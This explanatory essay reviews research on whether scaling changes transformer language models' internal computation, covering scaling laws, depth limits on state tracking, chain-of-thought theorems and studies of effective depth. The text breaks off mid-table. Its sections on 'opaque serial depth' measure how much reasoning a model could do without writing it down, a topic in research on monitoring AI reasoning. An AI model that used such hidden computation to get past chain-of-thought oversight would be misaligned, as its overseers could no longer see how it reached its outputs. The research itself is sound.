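# Does scaling change how transformer language models compute, or only how well?

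## What would it mean for scale to change a transformer's internal structure?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The network takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers have made these models far more capable, largely by scaling them, which means building them bigger and training them on more text. Researchers disagree about whether scaling alters the computation inside the network or only makes the same computation more accurate. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because "structure" can mean how the network's parts are connected, the algorithms it learns, the way it encodes concepts, or the information it carries forward in time.

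### One pass through the layers

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token's number into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The network keeps one vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, and every layer adds its output to it.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. At each position it computes three new vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the degree of match into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, an article that applies control theory to generative models, write the output at position t as

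y(t) = sum over all τ ≤ t of M(t, τ) · v(τ)

where v(τ) is the value at position τ and M(t, τ) is the weight on it. The weights depend on the text, so one and the same layer can draw on different places in different sentences. In their worked example the word "afternoon" spans two tokens, and "noon" takes almost all of its value from "after".

The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small two-layer network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out a full layer in equations that come down to three lines:

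a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, and Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. Each layer adds its update to the stream rather than replacing it, so a layer can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. This completes one forward pass. The model's design fixes the number of layers in a pass, regardless of how hard the question is. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts the usual range at 6 to about 100 layers.

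Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a new token cannot change the keys and values of the tokens before it. Software therefore stores these keys and values in a KV cache for reuse.

### Two kinds of time

A forward pass yields probabilities and nothing more. To produce text, a sampling program divides the logits by a number, the temperature, which sets how often unlikely tokens come up. It then draws one token at random, appends it and starts the next pass. Farid writes the loop as

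y(n+1) drawn from softmax(z(s(n)) / T), then s(n+1) = (s(n), y(n+1))

where s(n) is the text after n tokens, z stands for the logits, T is the temperature and y(n+1) is the new token.

A transformer generating text has two axes that could reasonably be called time. Amo Alonso and Pavone illustrate them with a user who wants a flight to Boston on Tuesday and a model that replies by asking whether morning or afternoon would suit. The model generates the reply one token at a time, and for each token, activity passes through every layer. Amo Alonso and Pavone also count positions in the text and turns of the conversation as axes, while Farid adds training as a third "clock". Training matters less here because the weights don't change while the model generates.

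A transformer can be described as a dynamical system, meaning a state and a rule that updates it, along either its layers or its tokens. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calls the path through the layers the vertical trajectory. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and the process stops after a fixed number of steps. Along the tokens, the state is the text itself, and the same network runs at each step for as long as the text keeps growing. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) treats the residual stream as a system that evolves over layers, though it acknowledges that transformers lack the built-in evolution over time of recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into the same computation.

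Adding layers to a transformer adds steps to each forward pass, but it doesn't change the outer loop, in which the model samples a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The claim that "scaling does not change the dynamics" can therefore be true of the outer loop and false of the forward pass.

Even in the outer loop, size can change how the system behaves. Farid studied repetition loops, in which a model keeps writing the same phrase, in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models. Larger models needed a higher temperature to escape the same kind of loop. The rule is the same at each size, so whether this counts as a change depends on whether the question is about the form of the rule or the trajectories it produces.

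### What the loss law measures

Scaling has two basic forms. Parameter scaling gives the network more weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Data scaling gives it more text to train on. The usual yardstick is the loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and the unit is the nat. The standard formula, as Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, state it, is

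L = c_N / N^a + c_D / D^b + L0

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constants c_N and c_D set the size of the penalties for too small a model and too little data. The exponents a and b set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable.

Researchers at DeepMind fitted this law in 2022 to a set of training runs, the Chinchilla models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives their constants for the parameter term as c_N = 406.4 and a = 0.339. With those values, the term adds 0.36 nats to the loss of a model with one billion parameters, 0.16 at ten billion, and 0.08 at a hundred billion. The first tenfold increase raises the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 22 percent, and the second by about 9 percent. The replication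 found nearly the same parameter exponent, 0.348, but a clearly different data exponent, 0.366 instead of the original 0.285.

The scaling law is a curve that fits well over the range where people have tested it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that scaling laws are local empirical models whose slopes differ between experimental regimes. Other curves can fit better. On one full grid of training runs, *Skaling* (2026) reports an R² of 0.998 for a newer formula and 0.995 for the Chinchilla form. It also reports that the newer formula's error is about a third as large when both are extrapolated in model size (0.47 against 1.48).

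The more serious limitation for the question of structure is that N does not distinguish depth from width. The parameter count grows roughly with depth times the square of width, so a model with 16 layers of width 4,096 and one with 64 layers of width 2,048 have about the same N and, by the formula, about the same loss. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained models of different shapes and found that a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. By the Chinchilla constants, the difference in parameter count should account for only about 0.005 nats, so nearly all of the gap must have another cause, most obviously shape. Liu and colleagues accordingly split the parameter term into one part for width and another for depth.

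None of these formulas describes the algorithm a network has learned. Two networks could reach the same loss with quite different algorithms, and a network could reorganise completely while its loss fell smoothly along the curve, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that nothing has changed inside.

### Four claims inside one

Several writers have argued that scale adds capability without changing a model's inner workings, though their claims differ. *Stateless Cognition*, a paper on the repository Zenodo, makes the bluntest claim, that the internal activity of language models is transient and wholly driven by input, and that larger models gain capacity without coming any closer to understanding. The paper defines understanding as requiring persistent internal state, so its premise already contains much of the conclusion. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a forum essay from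 the years after GPT-2, makes the more modest claim that most of the advance had already arrived with the smallest of the new models, and that scaling mainly serves to "de-noise" abilities those models already had. Csordás and colleagues conclude from experiments on the open Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models that deeper networks spread the same kinds of computation over more layers.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes two better known sceptics. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, says that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever says that the age of scaling has given way to a new age of research. Both are forecasts about the limits of scaling, and neither implies that a large model computes in the same way as a small one.

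On the other side, the philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, ties new abilities to changes in a network's internal dynamics. He relies on cases such as grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. But grokking happens during training at a fixed size, and Havlík himself denies that parameter count alone explains emergence, also listing architecture, data, training and prompting. His argument also rests largely on analogies with physics and biology, and he measures no circuits. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) leaves the question open, since no theory yet predicts which tasks can be solved by adding scale ("more is more") and which need a qualitative change in the network's internal structure.

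These writers would talk past each other less if they said which of four things they had in mind. Scale might leave unchanged:

1. the wiring, meaning the connections that designers fix before training starts;
2. the circuits, meaning the small sets of components that learn to carry out identifiable tasks, together with the use the model makes of its layers;
3. the geometry, meaning the way concepts correspond to directions and distances in the residual stream;
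4. the state, meaning whatever carries over from one token to the next, or from one request to a deployed model to the next.

Scaling leaves a transformer's wiring unchanged almost by definition, since it means training the same kind of model with more parameters or data. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes this design as purely feedforward, meaning that within a pass, activity moves only from shallow layers to deeper ones. Adding layers therefore lets the model carry out a longer chain of dependent steps in one pass, but the number of layers still limits the chain's length.

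A larger model can have the same wiring as a smaller one but different circuits, just as the same processor can run different programs. Evidence against the claim that circuits stay the same with scale would include a large model doing a task by a method that smaller models in its family don't use, or using its additional layers to build on intermediate results that the smaller models never compute. Some evidence suggests that size is the wrong variable to look at. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three types of circuit in six models and found that the attention mechanism predicted a circuit's shape more reliably than parameter count did. Circuits were confined to one or two attention heads in models where several heads share keys and values, but spread across more heads in models where each head has its own. However, six models is a small sample, and models with different attention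 mechanisms usually differ in training as well.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives at least a hint that a model's size affects the geometry of its representations. It tracked representations inside Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, during a dialogue. They barely moved in the 4-billion-parameter model. In the 12-billion-parameter model they moved in much the same way as in the study's larger main model, though somewhat less. This difference between sizes might still be one of degree. In a small, controlled setting, *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) found that a known geometric structure grew steadily sharper with more training steps, roughly along a power law, so the structure improved without being reorganised.

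The state claim follows partly from the wiring claim. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) points out that a chat system keeps the conversation outside the model and feeds all of it back in with every prompt. This is true of small and large models alike. But the wiring determines only which paths information can take. Training determines what a model puts into its KV cache for later tokens to use, and size could make a difference there.

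### Why the strongest models are poor evidence

Nobody disputes the gains in capability. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a practitioner's essay from August 2026, says that fluent English and grade-school arithmetic were once enough for developers, who now work on getting models to prove new theorems, invent attacks on unknown software flaws and build entire codebases. In November 2026, Amo Alonso and Pavone described generative models as performing tasks that range from proving a theorem to folding laundry. Models have also grown in size. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of 102 models, lists GPT-2 XL at 1.5 billion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion, nearly 1,900 times as many.

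Those gains can't simply be attributed to that growth. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* traces how developers shifted from scaling parameters and compute to scaling data and its quality, then reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), longer written reasoning and more computation per answer. Clear laws exist only for the relation between parameters, the amount of data from one fixed distribution, and loss on that distribution. The essay also observes that tiny models now outdo massive ones from a few years ago, and credits much of this to training data that are closer to the skills people want. Its author describes the essay as largely a practitioner's impression, but this example is enough to show that a difference in capability between two models is weak evidence of the effect of size, since capability can rise while size falls.

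Frontier systems combine all of these ingredients, often with new architectures and external tools, and outsiders cannot inspect the activations of the closed ones. If someone found a novel circuit in such a system, it might result from parameter count, reinforcement learning, or a change in the attention mechanism, and there would be no smaller but otherwise identical model to compare it with.

Cleaner evidence comes from open model families whose members differ mainly in size. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the same data in the same order, which isolates the effect of parameter count about as well as anyone has managed. But Liu and colleagues found that most families do not vary depth and width enough to separate their effects, and that pooling families would introduce differences in architecture and training. They instead used about 200 data points reconstructed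 from the Chinchilla runs.

The other drawback is that these model families are much smaller than the largest models. Pythia stops at 12 billion parameters. Raschka's catalogue lists Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 235 billion, but the largest is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only about 22 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it differs from its smaller relatives in design as well as size. The largest Qwen3 model that isn't a mixture of experts has 32 billion. Kimi K3 is almost ninety times bigger than that, and any claim about what happens inside models of its size rests, for now, mostly on extrapolation.

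## How many steps can a transformer take before it must write something down?

One limit follows from the architecture alone, so it applies to models of every size, including closed ones. Information in a forward pass only moves up through the layers, so a step that needs the previous step's result has to happen higher up. A model with 80 layers therefore has 80 rounds in which to build on its own results before it must output a token.

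A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but neither a longer prompt nor a wider residual stream adds sequential steps. The KV cache doesn't add any either, because a token at layer 30 reads only what earlier tokens stored at layer 30, and the result goes to layer 31. The model can send information from the top layer back to the bottom only by writing a token, which enters the next pass at the first layer.

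How far 80 rounds go depends on the task, and above all on whether its steps allow regrouping.

### Ten levels for 1,024 swaps

Suppose five cards lie in a row, and a list gives 1,024 instructions of the form "swap the cards in places 2 and 4". Carrying them out one at a time takes 1,024 steps, each dependent on the one before. But any two consecutive swaps can be merged into one rearrangement of the five places without knowing where any card is. The instructions therefore form 512 pairs, which can all be merged at the same time. The 512 results merge into 256, and after ten levels a single rearrangement remains, which turns the starting order into the final one. The method requires only that regrouping the swaps, while keeping them in order, doesn't change the result.

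Twenty levels would handle 1,048,576 swaps, the square of the 1,024 that ten levels handle. If each level takes a fixed number of layers, doubling the layers squares the length of list that a model can handle. Extra width helps far less, because to save levels, a layer would have to look up the result of a long run of swaps in a table. Five cards allow ten different swaps, so a table for all 1,024 swaps would need 10^1024 entries.

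Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove the general version. They start from TC0, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of logic gates whose depth stays the same however long the input is, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A gate may take any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote, which lets the circuit count in a single layer. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0.

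Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, two problems lie outside that class. One is recognising regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading one symbol at a time. Some of these patterns are easy, but tracking the cards, which have 120 possible orders, is hard. The other problem is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a chain of links leads from one point to another. This is similar to following a long chain of inferences. If the conjectures hold, no transformer of fixed depth can solve either problem for inputs of every length.

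The 2025 result is that a transformer can solve both problems if its number of layers grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input, even when it repeats one block of layers with the same weights. Without the extra depth, width would have to grow faster than any power of n, or the number of written reasoning steps faster than log n. By Merrill and Sabharwal's calculation, 32 layers suffice for strings of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for strings of up to 440,000, which works out to about four more layers each time the length doubles. For connectivity, 32 layers suffice for graphs of up to 128 points and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion.

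These figures also show why membership in TC0 settles little by itself. The class describes how the required depth grows as inputs become arbitrarily long, but a deployed model only receives inputs up to some maximum length. A shallow circuit can handle any finite set of inputs correctly if it is large enough to work as a lookup table. So even though transformers cannot track state over arbitrarily long inputs, a particular model may still be able to do so for every input it receives.

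The tree also has a limit, because merged steps have to stay compact. A run of card swaps, however long, reduces to one rearrangement of five places. But if the hidden state could take millions of values and each instruction could affect them all differently, a merged step would be a table with millions of rows. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) mentions planning in a changing environment as a problem that even circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve, under widely believed conjectures.

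### A state that climbs the layers

Mozer and colleagues are more worried about what trained models do than about what an ideal one could do. They write state tracking as

s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t))

where s(t) is the state after t inputs, x(t) is the newest input and f is the rule for updating. If a model applies f literally, s(t) has to sit in a higher layer than s(t−1). Each update pushes the state further up, and eventually no layers remain.

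A model can fail well before that point, because the lower layers at later tokens cannot access what a higher layer worked out at an earlier one. In an example from Mozer and colleagues, a user writes that Fred took the day off work, pulled out his fishing pole and drove to the bank, and asks whether he should wear boots or sandals. The model's advice assumes a river bank. But when the user then asks whether Fred is likely to find an ATM at this bank, the model replies that it is highly likely. Mozer and colleagues draw on work by Lepori and colleagues, who found that in Gemma 2 9B, the shallow layers at the word "bank" represent a mixture of both meanings, while the deep layers represent the river meaning. When the model processes the later question, its shallow layers cannot use that earlier result, and the association between banks and ATMs can override it.

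The dialogue comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. Mozer and colleagues note that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer, more powerful models make this error much less often. They still see the error as a sign of a basic limitation of the architecture. The improvement at least suggests that training can make the error much less common despite that limitation, but it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of better data.

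They also object that the log-depth theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers on hard regular languages, and report that the depth needed in practice closely matched the theory. A second set of experiments fits the theory less neatly. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to compose rearrangements of five objects in a single pass, and supplied the correct running result at every position during training. Models with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track for about 8, 30 and 110 steps.

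That is far better than one step per layer, so these models can't have been applying the updates one by one. Mozer and colleagues accept that trained models sometimes find such shortcuts. But each doubling of depth multiplied the length by a little under four, whereas the best construction would have squared it, taking 8 to 64 and 30 to 900. The longest inputs had 128 items, so the experiment could not have shown an increase to 900.

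He and colleagues also found a clear case where training misses an existing solution. One of their tasks combines two simpler systems of rearrangements, and a shallow circuit can solve it perfectly. At 128 items, their trained one-pass models got only a quarter of the answers right. The models had learned the part that can be solved by counting and performed at chance on the rest.

### What remains when the chain is gone

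In the same paper, He and colleagues prove a theorem that holds for any transformer, regardless of its training. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit (roughly, one in TC0) can reach on it. Suppose a model writes a chain of thought, and someone replaces the chain with filler, or anything else that doesn't depend on its content, before the model answers. The replacement and the final answer together take only a constant number of passes. A constant number of shallow computations is still shallow, so the accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. Any accuracy above the ceiling with the original chain must therefore have come from the chain's content.

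Two more theorems follow from the same reasoning. First, if a model exceeds the ceiling, no shallow procedure can produce its chain, even approximately, so the steps in the chain must build on one another. Second, a single shallow pass is enough to get the answer from the completed chain.

The main test case uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. On long random sequences of these rearrangements, shallow circuits do no better than guessing, which is right 1 time in 60 (0.0167). Small transformers trained to write every intermediate result answered perfectly at all lengths up to 128. When those written results were replaced, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188.

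In these experiments, models that wrote down only some of the intermediate results, at regular intervals, stayed at chance. Writing every second result should have been enough in principle, because one pass can easily combine two rearrangements. This again suggests that the failure comes from training rather than from a proven limit on what transformers can compute.

The theorem holds for models of every size, but only on sufficiently long inputs, and how long depends on the model. A deeper model can therefore do more in one pass at any given input length, but it has the same kind of limit at longer lengths.

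Larger models did better in some experiments but not in others. He et al. put the 60-rearrangement task into words for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 0.030, even on sequences of four rearrangements, and the models did equally badly on tasks that a shallow circuit can solve. The theorem can't explain failure on such short or easy problems. The models performed well below their structural limit at every size tested.

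On MATH-500, a set of competition problems whose ceiling is unknown, accuracy without a chain ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 across four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the largest model scored highest. The share of problems that depended on the chain stayed roughly constant, at 0.52 to 0.60, because larger models solved more problems in one pass but also used their chains to solve harder ones. Three of the four models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and the largest is Qwen3-32B, so some of the difference may come from training rather than size.

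### Putting a number on depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare models, since designs differ in what goes into a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed measuring opaque serial depth instead. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, mark the points where its state is readable as text, and take the longest path between two such points. The true depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Nobody knows a general way to find that circuit, so the published figures are upper bounds.

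Operations with many inputs count as more than one step. Adding n numbers two at a time takes log2 n levels, as merging the card swaps did. Counted this way, a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For an ordinary transformer, the path covers a single forward pass, because each new token is readable.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to newer models, including DiffusionGemma, which doesn't write token by token. The model starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes along the current tokens and vectors that people can't read directly.

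| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate state readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate state not readable | 608,016 |

Within Gemma 3, increasing the parameters 27-fold increased the depth 2.6-fold. DiffusionGemma's depth is either 1.1 or 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model it is based on, depending on how one judges the vectors. Engels and colleagues favour the lower figure. When they cut the vectors down to the eight most probable tokens at each position, performance on their benchmarks didn't drop. They also point out that the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher figure overstates the depth in typical use about threefold.

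The bounds can be loose. Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, has a much higher bound than the larger, dense 31B model, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tightened the definition. They fixed which operations count as one step and which text counts as readable. Their approximate formula for a standard transformer is

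depth ≈ L · (4·log2 d + log2 S + 17)

with L the number of layers, d the width and S the length of the text, and with each logarithm rounded up. Take a model with 64 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Its depth is 64 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 5,248. Doubling the width raises that to 5,504, an increase of 5 percent, while doubling the layers doubles it. Their more permissive operations also yield smaller numbers (1,954 for Gemma 3 1B), so it makes no sense to compare values across the two definitions.

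Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth grew roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26, so a model with ten times as many active parameters is about 1.8 times as deep. They found no open model that reasons in writing with a depth above 17,000, and they expect depth to double only every three to four years if training compute keeps growing at its historical rate. The evidence for closed models is a public statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the computation graphs of its present frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Designs that feed internal states back into the network could break this pattern by making the depth many times greater.

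A high opaque serial depth doesn't prove that a model does long reasoning without writing it down, because the measure counts how many unwritten steps a model could take, not how many it has learned to use. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 steps come from a routine that repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

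### How far deployed models get

Deployed models appear to use very little of it. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested models on a version of the card task. The prompt listed swaps among four coloured objects in four places, then asked where one of the objects ended up. With written reasoning switched off, OpenAI's models kept track for four to seven swaps, while seven models from various developers were not reliable at any length. At the point of failure, models could still usually report the last swap, and they could answer when the prompt supplied the final arrangement, so what they failed to do was update the arrangement. With reasoning switched on, 12 of 13 models improved, by a median factor of 4.6.

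An eight-layer transformer trained for the purpose managed about 110 steps on a harder version of this task, so depth can't be what limits a far deeper commercial model to seven. Either the model never learned the tree method in training, or it doesn't apply that method to a puzzle stated in words.

In their main experiment, Dai and Fan gave 205 models an even simpler task, which was to count identical items in a string, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to a model's limit, then collapsed over a narrow range of lengths. Across 77 models that could run with or without written reasoning, reasoning used 224 times as many tokens but did not change the median capacity. Their explanation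 is that a running total is useful only if the model can tell which item it belongs to, and identical items have nothing to mark their position.

Counting doesn't need a long chain of dependent steps, since the order of the items is irrelevant and a TC0 circuit can do it in one layer of majority gates. The collapse is therefore not evidence for the depth limit, and its cause must lie in how models have learned to represent numbers. An earlier version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, from May 2026, proposed that a model has a finite number of count-like internal states and uses them up, like someone counting on their fingers. In Gemma 3 27B, Dai and Fan could read the count off the activations along a straight line until the model made its first error, at 27 items, and then the pattern disappeared.

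Later work suggests that the count is weakened and distorted beyond the limit, but not lost. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, Dai and Fan found that an early layer still carried a weakened signal of the true count beyond the limit, but by the last layer the readout fell as the count rose. Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, likewise recovered the count from the activations of two models of about 30 billion parameters when the models answered incorrectly. They found that the representations of neighbouring numbers were three to six times closer together for high counts than for low ones. This is consistent with the model running out of distinguishable states while still retaining information about the total.

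Larger models count further. Among the 103 models with a published size, the rank correlation between capacity and total parameters was 0.69. These models come from many developers and years, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of size. Dai and Fan's *Supplementary Information* to the May version allows a closer comparison within one family, though it uses an older, more lenient measure. Qwen3.5 models with 27, 122 and 397 billion parameters reached 40, 52 and 80 items. Capacity doubled with nearly fifteen times the parameters, but the two larger models also differ in being mixtures of experts. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the 120-billion-parameter model counted about twice as far as the 20-billion one when both could reason in writing, but Dai and Fan saw no matching improvement in the internal count.

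Better models aren't always better counters, either. Over four releases of Claude Opus, the length of task the model could complete rose from 100 to 719 minutes, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Its counting capacity stayed near 600 across those releases, then fell to between 133 and 179 in later ones.

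## Do deeper models compute new things or the same things in smaller steps?

Few tokens in ordinary text require anything close to 1,024 card swaps. A deeper model could still use its extra layers to combine intermediate results that a shallower model has too few layers to combine, or it could carry out the shallower model's computation in smaller steps. To find out which, researchers measure effective depth, the last layer at which a model still builds new features rather than refining its next-token prediction. If larger models use their extra layers for new computation, they should use higher layers for hard questions than for easy ones, and their upper layers should contain things that small models lack.

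### What the upper layers do

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, with ten word problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics. They began with the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream:

|a(l) + m(l)| / |h(l)|

The bars stand for the length of a vector. This ratio was fairly steady in the lower half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. The direction of the updates changed at the same place. In roughly the second quarter of the network, most layers added updates that pointed against the residual stream, which erases features. From the middle onwards, the updates pointed along the stream, which strengthens features already there.

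The drop in relative size is weak evidence by itself. Every layer adds to the stream, so an update of the same size is a smaller share of it in later layers. Training also usually penalises large weights, which discourages the larger updates that would offset this. *Transformer Dynamics*, which tracked the stream through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 text samples, found that updates grew most steeply in the final third of the layers. Their relative size can still drop if the stream grows faster than they do.

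Skipping layers gives more direct evidence. Csordás and colleagues ran prompts with and without a given layer and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, rather than the average, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still show up. Skipping a layer in the upper half changed later updates much less than skipping one in the lower half, but affected the model's output about as strongly. The upper layers therefore seem to make largely separate corrections to the same prediction.

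They then left out a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect only on later tokens. Leaving out a layer in the upper half now had almost no effect. The architecture guarantees part of this result, since later tokens can use a layer's output only in the layers above it, and there are no layers above the top one. But it doesn't require the effect to drop sharply halfway up.

Another test uses the logit lens, which feeds the residual stream after an intermediate layer directly into the model's output step. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 70B, this early prediction began to approach the final one at about the layer where the other measures changed. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper half of the layers mainly refines the probabilities for the current token.

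The same division appeared in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, which differ about 50-fold in parameters. Qwen3 32B, however, used all its layers and started to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40. The 8B and 14B Qwen3 models behaved more like Llama, so the largest of the three used its layers differently, but one model can't establish a trend.

### Harder questions, same layers

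A model that solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller problems has to carry out the later steps in higher layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern with residual erasure, which replaces the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average vector that carries no information about the prompt. They then checked whether the answer changed. The highest layer at which erasure changes the answer shows how far up the network the model still needs that token.

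In an arithmetic problem, the numbers used in early and late steps all stopped mattering around the middle of the network. If the model had worked through the steps in order, it would have needed the later numbers at higher layers. The result was less clear for a question that chained two facts, but the upper half of the network again contributed little.

To compare many prompts, they reduced each one to a depth score:

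d = sum over l of l · e(l), divided by the sum over l of e(l)

The score is the average layer number weighted by e(l), the effect on later tokens of leaving out layer l. In a four-layer network, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from first layer to last give a score of 2, while effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 3. With 20 prompts per level, the score didn't rise with the difficulty of competition problems from the MATH dataset, or with the number of linked facts in questions from the MQuAKE dataset.

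MATH is a poor test of this, because a harder problem may need a longer solution without needing more computation for any single token. MQuAKE controls the number of steps better, but with only 20 prompts per level, the experiment could easily miss a modest effect.

In the same paper, Csordás and colleagues also report contrary evidence from 244-million-parameter models they trained from scratch on arithmetic. Some were standard transformers, and others used MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers. All of them used more depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when training scored only the answers, not the questions, whose wording and numbers no model can predict.

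A standard transformer can therefore learn to use more depth when a problem needs it. Pretraining on general text may discourage this, and fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic barely changed its use of depth. But the researchers judged the from-scratch models by eye on four examples, so this evidence is even weaker than the evidence on the large models.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, designed a cleaner test, in which the number of steps is known and the answer is a single token. Their prompts are short family stories. In one, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The model has to supply the word "daughter" to say how Elizabeth is related to Michael. Each story chains together 2 to 10 relations, and there are 100 stories of each length.

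In several of the largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no difference, but they got few answers right, so there was little to compare. Curth and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed the effect because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

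This looks like a change with scale, but the number of layers can't explain it. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, as many as the 1.5B version and eight fewer than the 3B version. If the difference between these models is real, it comes from width, training or some other factor that let the 7B model make better use of its layers.

Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. When they trained all the weights, the models used more layers for harder stories, but lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When they trained only the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer chains, but the logit lens showed that they solved short and long chains at about the same depth. The researchers suggest that general language modelling occupies layers that harder reasoning could otherwise use.

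### A constant share of a taller stack

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned these tests into numbers for four sizes of Qwen2.5. They located the end of effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where updates switch from erasing the stream to strengthening it, by cosine similarity, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones;
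- the layer where the gap between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum;
- the layer where the five likeliest tokens under the logit lens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3.

The table gives their GSM8K results for the instruction-tuned versions. Layer numbers start at zero, with the share of the network's total depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity | Logit-lens gap | Top-five overlap |
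|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 22 (0.82) | 23 (0.86) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 20 (0.75) | 25 (0.93) | 26 (0.96) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 32 (0.69) | 41 (0.88) | 45 (0.96) |
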